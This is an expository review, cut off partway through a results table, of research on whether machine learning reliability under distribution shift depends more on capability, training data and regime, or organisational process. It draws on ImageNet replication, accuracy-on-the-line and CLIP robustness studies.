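# Whether AI reliability under distribution shift depends more on training and process than on capability

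## What the question means and what would answer it

A machine learning system gets its behaviour from data. Engineers give it a large set of examples, such as correctly labelled photographs or billions of words of text, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs fit the examples. The engineers then test the system on examples they held back. They can infer from a good score how it will do on more data of the same sort, but not much else. Systems used in hospitals, on roads and at customer service desks keep receiving slightly different data, and they often do worse on it than they did in their tests. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift.

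People disagree about what determines how much reliability an AI system loses under distribution shift. Some expect the loss to shrink as models become larger and more capable. Others think it depends on how developers train a system, or on how carefully organisations test, release and monitor it. The answer matters to a developer who can afford either a larger model or broader data and more testers, and to a regulator deciding whether to examine test scores or working practices. But the question is imprecise. "Reliability" has several meanings, capability is itself a product of training, and the same facts can support opposite answers depending on what "depends more" means.

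### What can shift

Suppose a system has to predict an outcome $y$ from an input $x$. The joint distribution $P(x,y)$ describes how often each pair occurs. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in that distribution between two sources of data. This definition is very broad, so it helps to factor the distribution as $P(x)P(y|x)$, or equally as $P(y)P(x|y)$, and ask which factor changed.

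In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but its pixels look little like anything in the training set.

In label shift the outcome rates change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the case of a pandemic: the disease produces the same symptoms as before, but a person with those symptoms is now likelier to have it. There is a neat repair for this kind if somebody knows the new rates, because Bayes' theorem gives

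$$P_{\text{new}}(y|x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y|x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Suppose 1% of patients had the disease in the model's training data and 10% have it now. If the model gives a patient a 20% chance of having the disease, the actual chance is now about 73%. Correcting for this requires no retraining, but someone has to notice that the rate has changed.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y|x)$, the relation between inputs and labels. The textbook's example is the American name for soft drinks, which varies by region. A model that learned the name used in one region will be confidently wrong in another, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs will not flag the problem because the inputs look normal.

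Distribution shift can also come from a deliberate attack. Spammers work out which messages a filter catches and write new ones unlike any it was trained on. Because they are searching for failures, the filter's weakest spot matters much more than its average performance on ordinary messages.

*Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates the limits of reliability with a case in which the inputs keep exactly the same distribution but every label flips, so that all cats are now "dogs". Nobody could detect this change from the inputs alone. No system, however capable or well trained, can be reliable under every conceivable shift, so a claim of reliability has to name the shifts it covers. A big shift also doesn't necessarily cause a big loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the damage depends on which features changed and how robust the system is to those changes. It also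 notes that more can change for interactive systems, such as AI agents (language models that act through software tools): permissions, feedback, other actors, and the situations the agent's own actions create.

Data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. By this definition, images from another hospital's scanner are out-of-distribution for a model that recognises tumours. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls such images "near-distribution" and uses "out-of-distribution" only for cases like a new type of tumour.

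### Reliability and average accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the long-standing engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions of use. The paper argues that this definition transfers badly to AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the demands an agent will meet, and the conditions of use change as software and users change. A looser definition is therefore needed, in which a reliable system consistently performs as required across the conditions it meets in use, and its failures are foreseeable and limited. Robustness is the part of reliability that concerns how little performance falls when inputs or conditions change.

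Average accuracy can hide nearly all of it. Rabanser and colleagues compare two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks. The other has a 60% chance on every task, every time. An operator can learn what the former is good for and keep it to that. If the latter has to do a task correctly five times running, its chance is 0.6 to the fifth power, about 8%, and no choice of task improves it. (Consistency of this kind is one of four dimensions in their scheme, beside robustness, predictability and safety.)

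Changes in wording produce a similar gap. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates the share of questions that a model gets right on at least one phrasing from the share it gets right on every phrasing. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) applies the stricter standard in a score called reliable@k, which counts a success only if the model handles all *k* related prompts in a set. The ordinary benchmark score uses one phrasing per question, so it can't measure the difference between the two shares.

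### Capability, scale, training regime and process

Capability here means how well a system performs on standard tests under the conditions its builders had in mind. Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) observes that model families differ in how many parameters they need for a given level of capability. So either of the claims "larger models are more reliable" and "more capable models are more reliable" could be true without the other, though people often use "capable" and "large" interchangeably.

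The training regime is the set of choices a developer makes about training at a given model size. It includes the data, the training objective, and any adversarial training, which means training on inputs constructed to make the model fail. For language models, it also includes post-training, which uses examples, human feedback or reinforcement learning to turn a base model that only continues text into an assistant.

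Process is what people do around the model: how they evaluate it, which candidate they select, when they release it, and how they monitor it and respond to incidents. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, sort reliability techniques by stage, and the stages cover both training and process, from training data and pre-training to selecting a finished model and detecting unfamiliar inputs after release. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, take a much broader view and count procurement, staff incentives and political-economic forces as parts of an AI system. Monitoring is part of process, but it can lead to more training when it reveals a decline in performance. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* recommends that hospitals track a model's performance over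 time and expects that they will need to retrain it periodically.

The overlap is worse for data. The amount of data counts as scale and the kind of data as training regime, but enlarging a dataset usually changes both. Doubling an image set with more pictures from the same websites is mostly a change of scale. If the added images are sketches and night scenes, the regime has changed too, and nobody can tell from the number of images alone which change affected reliability.

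Capability is even harder to separate from training, because training produces it. Better data raises test scores, so part of training's effect on reliability runs through capability, which makes capability a mediator in causal terms. Training may also affect reliability directly, without changing the test score. Crediting capability with everything that accompanies high scores therefore includes some of training's contribution, while comparing only models with equal scores leaves out the part of training's effect that runs through capability. The version of the question that evidence can settle is whether training changes reliability beyond its effect on the test score. For image classifiers, this is measured by effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data above what in-distribution accuracy predicts. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications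 in AI Governance* (2026) lists building capability, repairing drift and hardening a model against hostile or unfamiliar inputs as separate training objectives, a division that makes most sense if training has a direct effect on reliability.

### What "depends more" can mean

If two airlines fly the same type of aircraft and one has far more accidents, the aircraft's design cannot explain the difference, but maintenance might. Both airlines still need a sound design to fly safely. And if the safer airline's maintenance is already excellent, its cheapest further improvement may be a redesigned cockpit display. What airline safety "depends on more" could therefore mean what explains the difference in accidents, what safety requires, or what would improve safety most cheaply.

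Which factor explains more of the difference between AI systems depends on which systems are in the sample. If one laboratory trains twenty models of different sizes on the same recipe, training regime explains none of the difference between them, because it never varies. Size likewise explains none of the difference between equal-sized models trained on different data. A finding that scale "accounts for" most of the variation therefore describes the models sampled and may not hold for others.

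If the question is which factor gives more improvement for the same effort, the answer depends on where a system already stands. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a formula that shows why. Leaving out the smaller terms, and writing *a* and *b* for his exponents, it gives a language model's loss (its prediction error) as

$$L(N,D) = \max\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}},\ \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right) + H(Y|X)$$

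where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training data, and *A* and *B* are constants. Only the larger of the two fractions counts. If data is the scarce resource, adding parameters gains nothing until the developer adds data. Both resources are scale in the terms used here, and the loss concerns the mix of tasks the model trained on, so the formula settles nothing about shift. It does show how a factor can matter a great deal for one system and not at all for another.

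Whether a factor is indispensable is a separate question, and more than one factor can be. A model that cannot read an X-ray will not become a reliable radiologist under any monitoring scheme. Supplying missing information may also be indispensable. Majumdar's last term, $H(Y|X)$, is the uncertainty that remains because the input lacks relevant information, and no model of any size can remove it. If that information exists elsewhere, people or software around the model can supply it by retrieving a document or ordering another test.

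### Comparisons that separate the factors

To isolate the effect of model size, a researcher trains models of several sizes on the same data, with the same objective and post-training, and measures how each performs under shift. Developers often train their larger models on more data as well, which makes the effects of size and data hard to separate. Even a controlled comparison measures only the total effect of size, so a researcher still can't tell whether size helped by raising capability or in some other way.

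To isolate the effect of the training regime, a researcher keeps model size fixed and changes the data, the objective or the post-training. The most informative comparison is between two such models that also have the same in-distribution accuracy. If they perform differently on shifted data, capability as measured by the in-distribution test cannot explain the difference.

Testing the effect of process requires comparing one model, with identical parameters, under different arrangements. For example, two hospitals might run the same software with different rules about who checks its alarms. In practice, this is the weakest of the designs, because the hospitals will also have different patients, so the shift will differ too. Comparing one hospital before and after it changes its rules is better, provided its patients have stayed much the same.

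An ideal experiment would train models of several sizes under each of several training regimes. Adversarial training might help large models a lot and small ones only a little, in which case there would be no single answer to which factor matters more. Such experiments are expensive. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for model size, training data and scaffolding (the software that connects an agent to its tools), arguing that the effects of these factors can't be separated otherwise.

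People mostly compare two products on the market instead, which rarely helps because the products differ in parameters, data, post-training, filters, monitoring and customers all at once. A company that can pay for the largest model can probably also pay for the most testing, so these factors tend to increase together. Outsiders also often can't find out what varied. Rabanser and colleagues note that the leading developers keep their training pipelines proprietary, so no one outside can confirm whether a developer trained for a given kind of reliability or got it as a by-product. Comparisons between successive versions of one product have the same problems. The exception is a comparison within a family of models that a developer releases in several sizes with a documented training recipe.

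### Three positions

The logical case for capability is that a model that is right every time is also consistent, and can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. On this view, an agent that fails when a user rephrases a request hasn't fully learned the task, and a better model will have. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument for a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind current language models. It finds that the amount of hostile change in the task that the model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so four times the capacity gives twice the tolerance. Its main stated limitation is the idealised linear setting. Rabanser and colleagues, who consider the logical argument as an objection to their own work, reply that it holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, and that short of this limit two models with equal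 scores can fail in very different ways. That seems right, but it leaves open how fast the differences shrink as scores rise, which is an empirical question.

Majumdar disputes the assumption that enough scale brings perfect reliability on any task. He defines a ceiling for each task, the fraction of the uncertainty about the output that the input can resolve, and proves that no model can exceed it. This result does not favor training over capability, because the ceiling depends on the task and limits a carefully trained model as much as one that is merely large. For a fully specified task such as arithmetic, the ceiling is 100%, so the proof does not rule out perfect reliability there.

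People who think reliability depends more on training start from the idea that a model learns what its training rewards. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector for driverless cars partly on images from a video game engine. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector learned to recognise that texture. It did very well on other images from the engine but was useless in a real car. Nothing in the engine's images penalised this shortcut, so they would not have steered a larger detector away from it either. It is less clear whether this applies to the largest current models. Their developers train them on such varied data that many shortcuts of this kind no longer work, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more scale from the effect of better data.

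The remaining position treats reliability as a property of the whole organisation and system. Kroll and colleagues take this view from safety engineering, where accidents can occur even when every component meets its specification. In one of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for using it in the new airliner. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, nobody told pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. This is also a case of distribution shift, because Boeing applied evidence from one set of conditions to another.

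*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids that ran dangerous technology with few accidents. Their crews study near misses, distrust simple explanations, and let any member halt operations. Dietterich wants people and AI systems to follow the same practices as a combined team, and his example comes close to comparing one model under two processes. Police who use face recognition to find wanted people at a public event can have staff check every alarm, but an officer using it through a body camera can't check an alarm while facing someone who may be armed. Dietterich would not deploy the technology in the second case.

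This position is hard to test because "the whole system" can account for any result. If a model fails, somebody chose to release it, so process is to blame by definition. To make a testable claim, its defenders have to name a practice and show that failures fall when an organisation adopts it. The aviation comparison also supports both sides. Kroll and colleagues accept that sound components are necessary, and aviation has them. Flight software has to behave deterministically, and certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Airline procedures work on top of parts whose failure rates engineers can state in advance, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

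## Image classifiers tested on new images

The best evidence that reliability follows capability comes from image classifiers, programs that assign each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. They need so little computing power that researchers can train hundreds of them and test them all on the same unfamiliar pictures. For many kinds of unfamiliar picture, a classifier's ordinary test score predicts its score on those pictures almost exactly.

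### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. For about a decade, research groups competed on the same ImageNet test images and adjusted their models based on the results, so the models' scores might have become specific to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by recreating the test set with new images. They collected photographs from Flickr, where the originals came from, uploaded at around the same time, and paid online workers to select the ones that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each image. The researchers also showed workers some of the original test images, and then chose 10,000 new images that workers had selected about as often as the originals.

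Every model did worse on the new images, generally by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that made this kind of model popular, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted each model's new score, in percent, from its old one:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

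The slope is a little above 1, so more accurate models lost slightly less. This counts against the idea that research groups had overfitted to the old images. Later models had the most opportunity for that, so their lead should have shrunk on the new images, and it grew. (Overfitting that cost every model the same amount would still fit the data, as Recht and colleagues concede.)

The more likely cause is the choice of photographs. When the researchers built a test set from the images that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, instead of 11.8 points lower. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels. The difference in accuracy between them is about as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, leaving out AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy. The team also rebuilt the test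 set of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and found that the new images that were hardest for models were not significantly harder for people.

### How widely the relation holds

A replica of one test set is a very mild shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Seven of the shifts were natural, meaning that nobody had altered the images. The researchers measured how well a line fitted the scores with $r^2$, which is 1 if the line predicts every model's shifted accuracy exactly. It was 1.00 for the rebuilt ImageNet test set and 0.95 for ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in a variety of scenes. Among the four datasets collected independently of ImageNet, the lowest value was 0.83, for video frames whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly.

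*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 3,000 trained models and extends well beyond ImageNet. $r^2$ was 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years, scored on the region of the world where each model did worst, and above 0.99 for CIFAR-10 models tested on pictures from other collections. It was lower for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, at 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. The models included neural networks of many designs and much older methods, such as classifying a picture by its nearest neighbours in the training set, and in most of the tests they fell on the same line.

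Miller and colleagues also varied one factor at a time: model size and other settings, the length of training, and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Each change moved models up or down the line without moving the line itself. So for these shifts, larger models and models trained on more data of the same kind were more robust only to the extent that they were more accurate.

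### Why the fit uses probits

A straight line fitted to raw percentages can predict impossible accuracies. The line Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 has a slope of 1.69 and would give a negative accuracy to any model that scored below 43% on the original images. Researchers therefore transform both accuracies before fitting a line. The probit transform, written $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The transformed scale has no minimum or maximum, and a gain from 98% to 99% is much larger on it than a gain from 50% to 51%.

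Recht and colleagues give a toy model in which this transform produces a line. Every image has a difficulty $\tau$, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Every classifier has a skill $s$ and labels an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the images gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

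A second test set has a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but the classifier's $s$ stays the same. Both transformed accuracies are linear in $s$, so they are linear in each other.

They offer this as an illustration and warn against taking it as the true explanation. Still, it shows that a line would appear if the models differed in only a single number and an image that was hard for one was hard for all. If some models had a separate skill with odd camera angles, they would scatter away from the line on a test set full of such angles. A tight line suggests that the models in the sample have much the same strengths and weaknesses, in different amounts.

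The relation also depends on the kind of shift. Miller and colleagues prove a version of the result for simple linear classifiers, assuming the shift moves the data partly in a random direction unrelated to what the classifiers learned. The relation then gets closer to a perfect line as the number of input dimensions grows. If an adversary who knows the classifiers picks the direction instead, the relation can break down completely.

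### Effective robustness

The line gives researchers a way to separate robustness from accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit it to standard models, those trained without any special robustness measure, and call the shifted accuracy it predicts $\beta$. Effective robustness is then

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in-dist}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose the baseline on the probit scale is a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5. Models A and B both score 84% in-distribution, for which the baseline predicts 69% on shifted data. Model A scores 69%, so its effective robustness is zero. Model B scores 75%, so its effective robustness is 6 points, and in-distribution accuracy can't explain the difference between the two. Model C scores 98% in-distribution and 94% on shifted data. This is exactly on the baseline, so its effective robustness is also zero, but it is still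 the best of the three to use under this shift.

For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies a robustness technique to a given model. A technique can score well on effective robustness and badly on relative robustness, as adversarial training did on sets of nearly identical video frames, where each model was scored on the frame that was hardest for it. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of these tests. But in comparisons between versions of the same network, adversarial training lowered shifted accuracy by 8.5 points on average. The trained models beat the baseline mostly because their ordinary accuracy was lower, which lowered the baseline.

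### What moves a model off the line

Most deliberate attempts to improve robustness did very little. The testbed included 86 models with measures meant to improve it, such as adversarial training, distorted training images or a modified architecture, and nearly all of them stayed close to the line on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. Robustness to artificial distortions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on that test set (0.24), and resistance to attacks correlated almost not at all (−0.05).

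Only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped across several natural shifts, and the gains on ordinary photographs were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Another network trained on about 300 times the usual amount of data was 0.23 points below the line, so more data was not enough by itself. When Taori and colleagues trained on random fractions of ImageNet, accuracy changed but effective robustness did not.

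Results were quite different on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training on extra data raised effective robustness by up to 29.1 points. One adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points of effective robustness, and its accuracy on these images rose by 5.7 points. So a technique that looks useless on new photographs may work well on drawings, and any general judgment of "robustness training" depends heavily on which shifts the testers included.

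The training objective can also matter. Most classifiers learn to predict the label from the image. A generative classifier learns what the images in each category look like and picks the category that makes the image most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares the two kinds on five standard benchmarks. It finds that on two of them, one of face images and one of online comments, generative classifiers do better under shift than expected from their in-distribution accuracy. Results on a third benchmark suggest the same but are noisy.

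### Where the relation weakens or reverses

That third benchmark is Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. A model has to decide whether an image contains tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital whose images weren't used in training. Miller and colleagues found no usable linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread.

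In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same images using ten networks that differed only in their random starting point. They retrained the last layer of each network many times and recorded accuracy after one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. Because the in-distribution differences were small, the team trained more models with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These models covered a wider range of in-distribution accuracy, and as it increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

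Earlier studies could easily have missed this reversal. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks together. They also found reversals, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets. Developers usually keep the version of a model that scores best on in-distribution data, and in these cases that process discards the version that would do best under shift.

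Shortcuts like the roadside texture can reverse the relationship between accuracy in-distribution and accuracy under shift. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. A model that relies more on the grass does better in-distribution but worse on shifted pictures that put the camels on grass.

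*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends this account to training data with wrong labels. To fit a mislabelled picture, a model has to use some irrelevant detail that sets the picture apart, because the features that identify the object point to the correct label. Each such detail does little harm on familiar data, but the small errors add up under a shift that changes many irrelevant details at once. For a linear classifier, the paper proves that the chance of the shift overturning a positive answer is at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. The proof assumes that the shift moves those features against the classifier's weights and that the original answer was not too clear-cut.

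The researchers tested this on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. Among more than 400 models, in-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together when the labels were clean. When the researchers corrupted each training label with probability 0.5 and let the models memorise the training set, the relation reversed. When they kept the corrupted labels but stopped training before the models memorised them, the relation was positive again, though weaker. The reversal therefore required both wrong labels and memorisation, and further experiments indicated that it also required the misleading clue. In a simulation with a constant label error rate, a larger dataset raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because it contained more wrong labels to memorise.

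The satellite experiment had a far higher rate of corrupted labels than a carefully made dataset would, so it shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. However, in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) found a similar pattern in several large real-world datasets.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the harmful shift

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight line might be so common because benchmarks rarely include shifts that lower the accuracy of models relying on the wrong feature. For example, if cows still stand on grass in the new photographs, the test can't reveal that a model relies on the grass to recognize them. The researchers derive the conditions under which a shift does reveal such reliance, and show that the line disappears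 when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, so they judge those datasets unsuitable for testing this kind of failure.

A more optimistic reading of the same finding is that harmful shifts may be scarce in the world, if they are scarce even in datasets that researchers collected to study shift. In that case, developers should normally expect results to follow the line.

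*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between hundreds and 4,200 models per dataset, then used an algorithm to search the shifted test examples for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. In a dataset of chest X-rays that models classified as normal or abnormal, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on all 71,433 shifted images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The rise in overall shifted accuracy must have come from the remaining images, about a quarter of the set. The largest subset with a clear reversal made up about half of a dataset of online comments and a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% of a set in which the shifted images were sketches.

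The researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another, because anyone who searches tens of thousands of images for a bad subset will find one. The reversal persisted, in a weaker form, even when the two groups came from different families of architecture. Images chosen at random kept the positive relation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no relation, so the subsets are not just collections of hard cases. This is good evidence that the reversals are real, but their practical meaning is less clear, because for most of the datasets nobody can describe what the selected images have in common. The X-rays are a partial exception, since the more accurate models did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs and with an enlarged central chest area.

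Large models trained on images and text together, but not specifically on these tasks, mostly kept a strong positive relation on the same subsets. The researchers caution against reading this result as robustness, though it might seem to favor capability. The models' training data may already include these public datasets, or both halves of the comparison may be equally unfamiliar to the models.

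### What the correlation says about cause

Some of the evidence for the line comes from experiments in which Miller and colleagues changed the size of models and the amount of training data. Accuracy on the shifted images changed by about as much as the line predicted. So for shifts like these, when adding parameters or more data of the same kind makes a model more accurate on familiar images, it also makes the model more accurate on unfamiliar ones. A developer choosing between two models trained on the same data, and knowing nothing else about them, should take the more accurate one.

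In-distribution and shifted accuracy rise together when training teaches the model features that hold in both settings, such as the shape of a cow. In the simulation with wrong labels, extra data raised in-distribution accuracy, but shifted accuracy fell. So the link between the two scores doesn't show that accuracy itself produces robustness, and whether a gain in accuracy carries over to shifted data depends on how the model achieved it.

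In the main experiments of Miller and colleagues, all the models in a comparison were also trained on the same dataset, so a high $r^2$ is no evidence that the choice of dataset matters little. Nor does $r^2$ measure the drop in accuracy that all the models share. The ImageNet line fits very closely, yet every model on it lost at least ten percentage points. The best model in the study scored 82.9% on the old images. If the formula held at higher scores, a model would need about 93% on the old images to score 82.9% on the new ones.

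Miller and colleagues had models trained only on ImageNet label old and new CIFAR-10 pictures. These models formed a separate line, with a smaller gap in accuracy between the old and new pictures. Every model on the original line had trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, so that training seems to cause some of their shared loss. The remaining gap suggests that the new pictures are also somewhat harder for current methods.

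## Image models trained on different data

The best-known exception to the straight line is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. On the rebuilt ImageNet test set, CLIP models lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy, roughly half the usual drop. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so researchers couldn't tell from its scores alone which difference caused the smaller drop.

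### How CLIP works

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same with text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. The training objective is contrastive, meaning that it pushes the numbers for an image and its own caption closer together and the numbers for mismatched pairs further apart. To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the text whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

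Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the text in the training data, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective. They left out model size because OpenAI had already compared CLIP models of different sizes and architectures and found that neither affected effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts).

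### Testing the causes one at a time

To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 ImageNet training pictures back to Flickr and retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. They trained one model on the pictures and this text using CLIP's method, and trained the same image network as an ordinary classifier on the pictures and their ImageNet labels. The CLIP-style model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on the rebuilt test set. An ordinary classifier trained on 30% of the pictures scored 29.3% and 23.1%, and one trained on 40% scored 33.8% and 27.6%. At equal accuracy, the text brought no extra robustness. Reusing the text network from OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

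The next experiment kept the source of the pictures but removed almost all the text. It used YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million Flickr pictures with captions. CLIP models trained on this set do have effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from the pictures alone and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a narrower task. They made the labels with a simple search for category names in the captions, which gave usable labels for only 11% of the pictures. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions did only slightly better, with 37.9% and 19.9%.

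Prompts did not explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred variations, some with random words around the category name, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, which also happens when random guesses are mixed into a model's predictions. Several contrastive methods applied to ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness. To rule out the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that training on random fractions of a dataset changes accuracy but not effective robustness. The remaining candidate was the source of the images, which they conclude accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. They argue that text helped only indirectly, because captioned pictures don't need hand labeling and OpenAI could therefore collect a much more varied set.

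The evidence that text doesn't explain CLIP's robustness is convincing, but the experiments don't fully support the conclusion that variety in the images does. Although they show that Flickr pictures from YFCC produce more effective robustness than ImageNet pictures, they don't measure how diverse either collection is, and the two differ in other ways. The evidence that quantity doesn't explain it is also indirect, because CLIP's training set is proprietary and the experiments used random fractions of other datasets instead.

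### Quantity against variety

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that quantity matters most and diversity hardly at all. The researchers pretrained networks on various sets of images, fine-tuned them on 129,809 photographs from wildlife cameras, and tested them on photographs from cameras elsewhere. For each pretraining set, they fitted a line through the scores of networks of several designs, so a higher line meant more effective robustness. Pretraining on 5,000 ImageNet images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining. With 25,000 images the line was clearly higher, and it kept rising as the researchers added more.

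Changing the content of the pretraining set had little effect on robustness. Networks pretrained on ImageNet's inanimate objects were as robust as networks pretrained on its animals, even though the final task was to recognise animals. With the total fixed at 60,000 pictures, using four times as many categories with a quarter as many pictures in each made no difference. It also didn't matter whether a category such as "dog" contained many breeds or a few. Coarser labels reduced robustness, but networks pretrained with only five broad labels were still more robust than networks without pretraining.

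The two findings conflict less than they seem to. In the studies that Fang and colleagues relied on, the extra pictures came from the same source as the test pictures. The wildlife networks received extra pictures from a different source, so they saw a wider range than the wildlife photographs alone provided. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained networks on random fractions of JFT, Google's internal set of 300 million pictures, and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Larger fractions raised the peak in effective robustness, up to a plateau. So extra data seems to help when it comes from outside the set that defines the task.

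"Diversity" also means different things in the two studies. Ramanujan and colleagues varied the number of categories or breeds within curated collections that were already fairly mixed, and they note that their result would not hold in an extreme case, such as one image repeated many times. When they compared very different sources, composition mattered a great deal. Natural-looking pictures gave much more robustness than ten times as many computer-generated fractals. Images from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text, did as well as real photographs at 150,000 images but slightly worse at a million.

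More pretraining data must also stop helping at some point on the wildlife task. CLIP models fine-tuned on the wildlife photographs fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet, although OpenAI had pretrained CLIP on about 300 times as many images. On a dataset of satellite images, pretraining didn't raise the line at all, and Ramanujan and colleagues leave open why the two tasks differ.

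### Robustness on a data budget

Few developers can collect 400 million pictures. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) examined how robust a model can be when trained on fewer. They assembled pictures of 100 ImageNet categories from four sources and trained the same network, a ResNet-50, on different amounts and mixtures of them. They averaged its accuracy over four shifted test sets, including sketches and artistic renditions. The smallest training set in the table below has about 120,000 pictures.

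| Training pictures | Relative amount | Ordinary accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet categories | 1× | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same, plus OpenImages | 2× | 90.4% | 51.1% |
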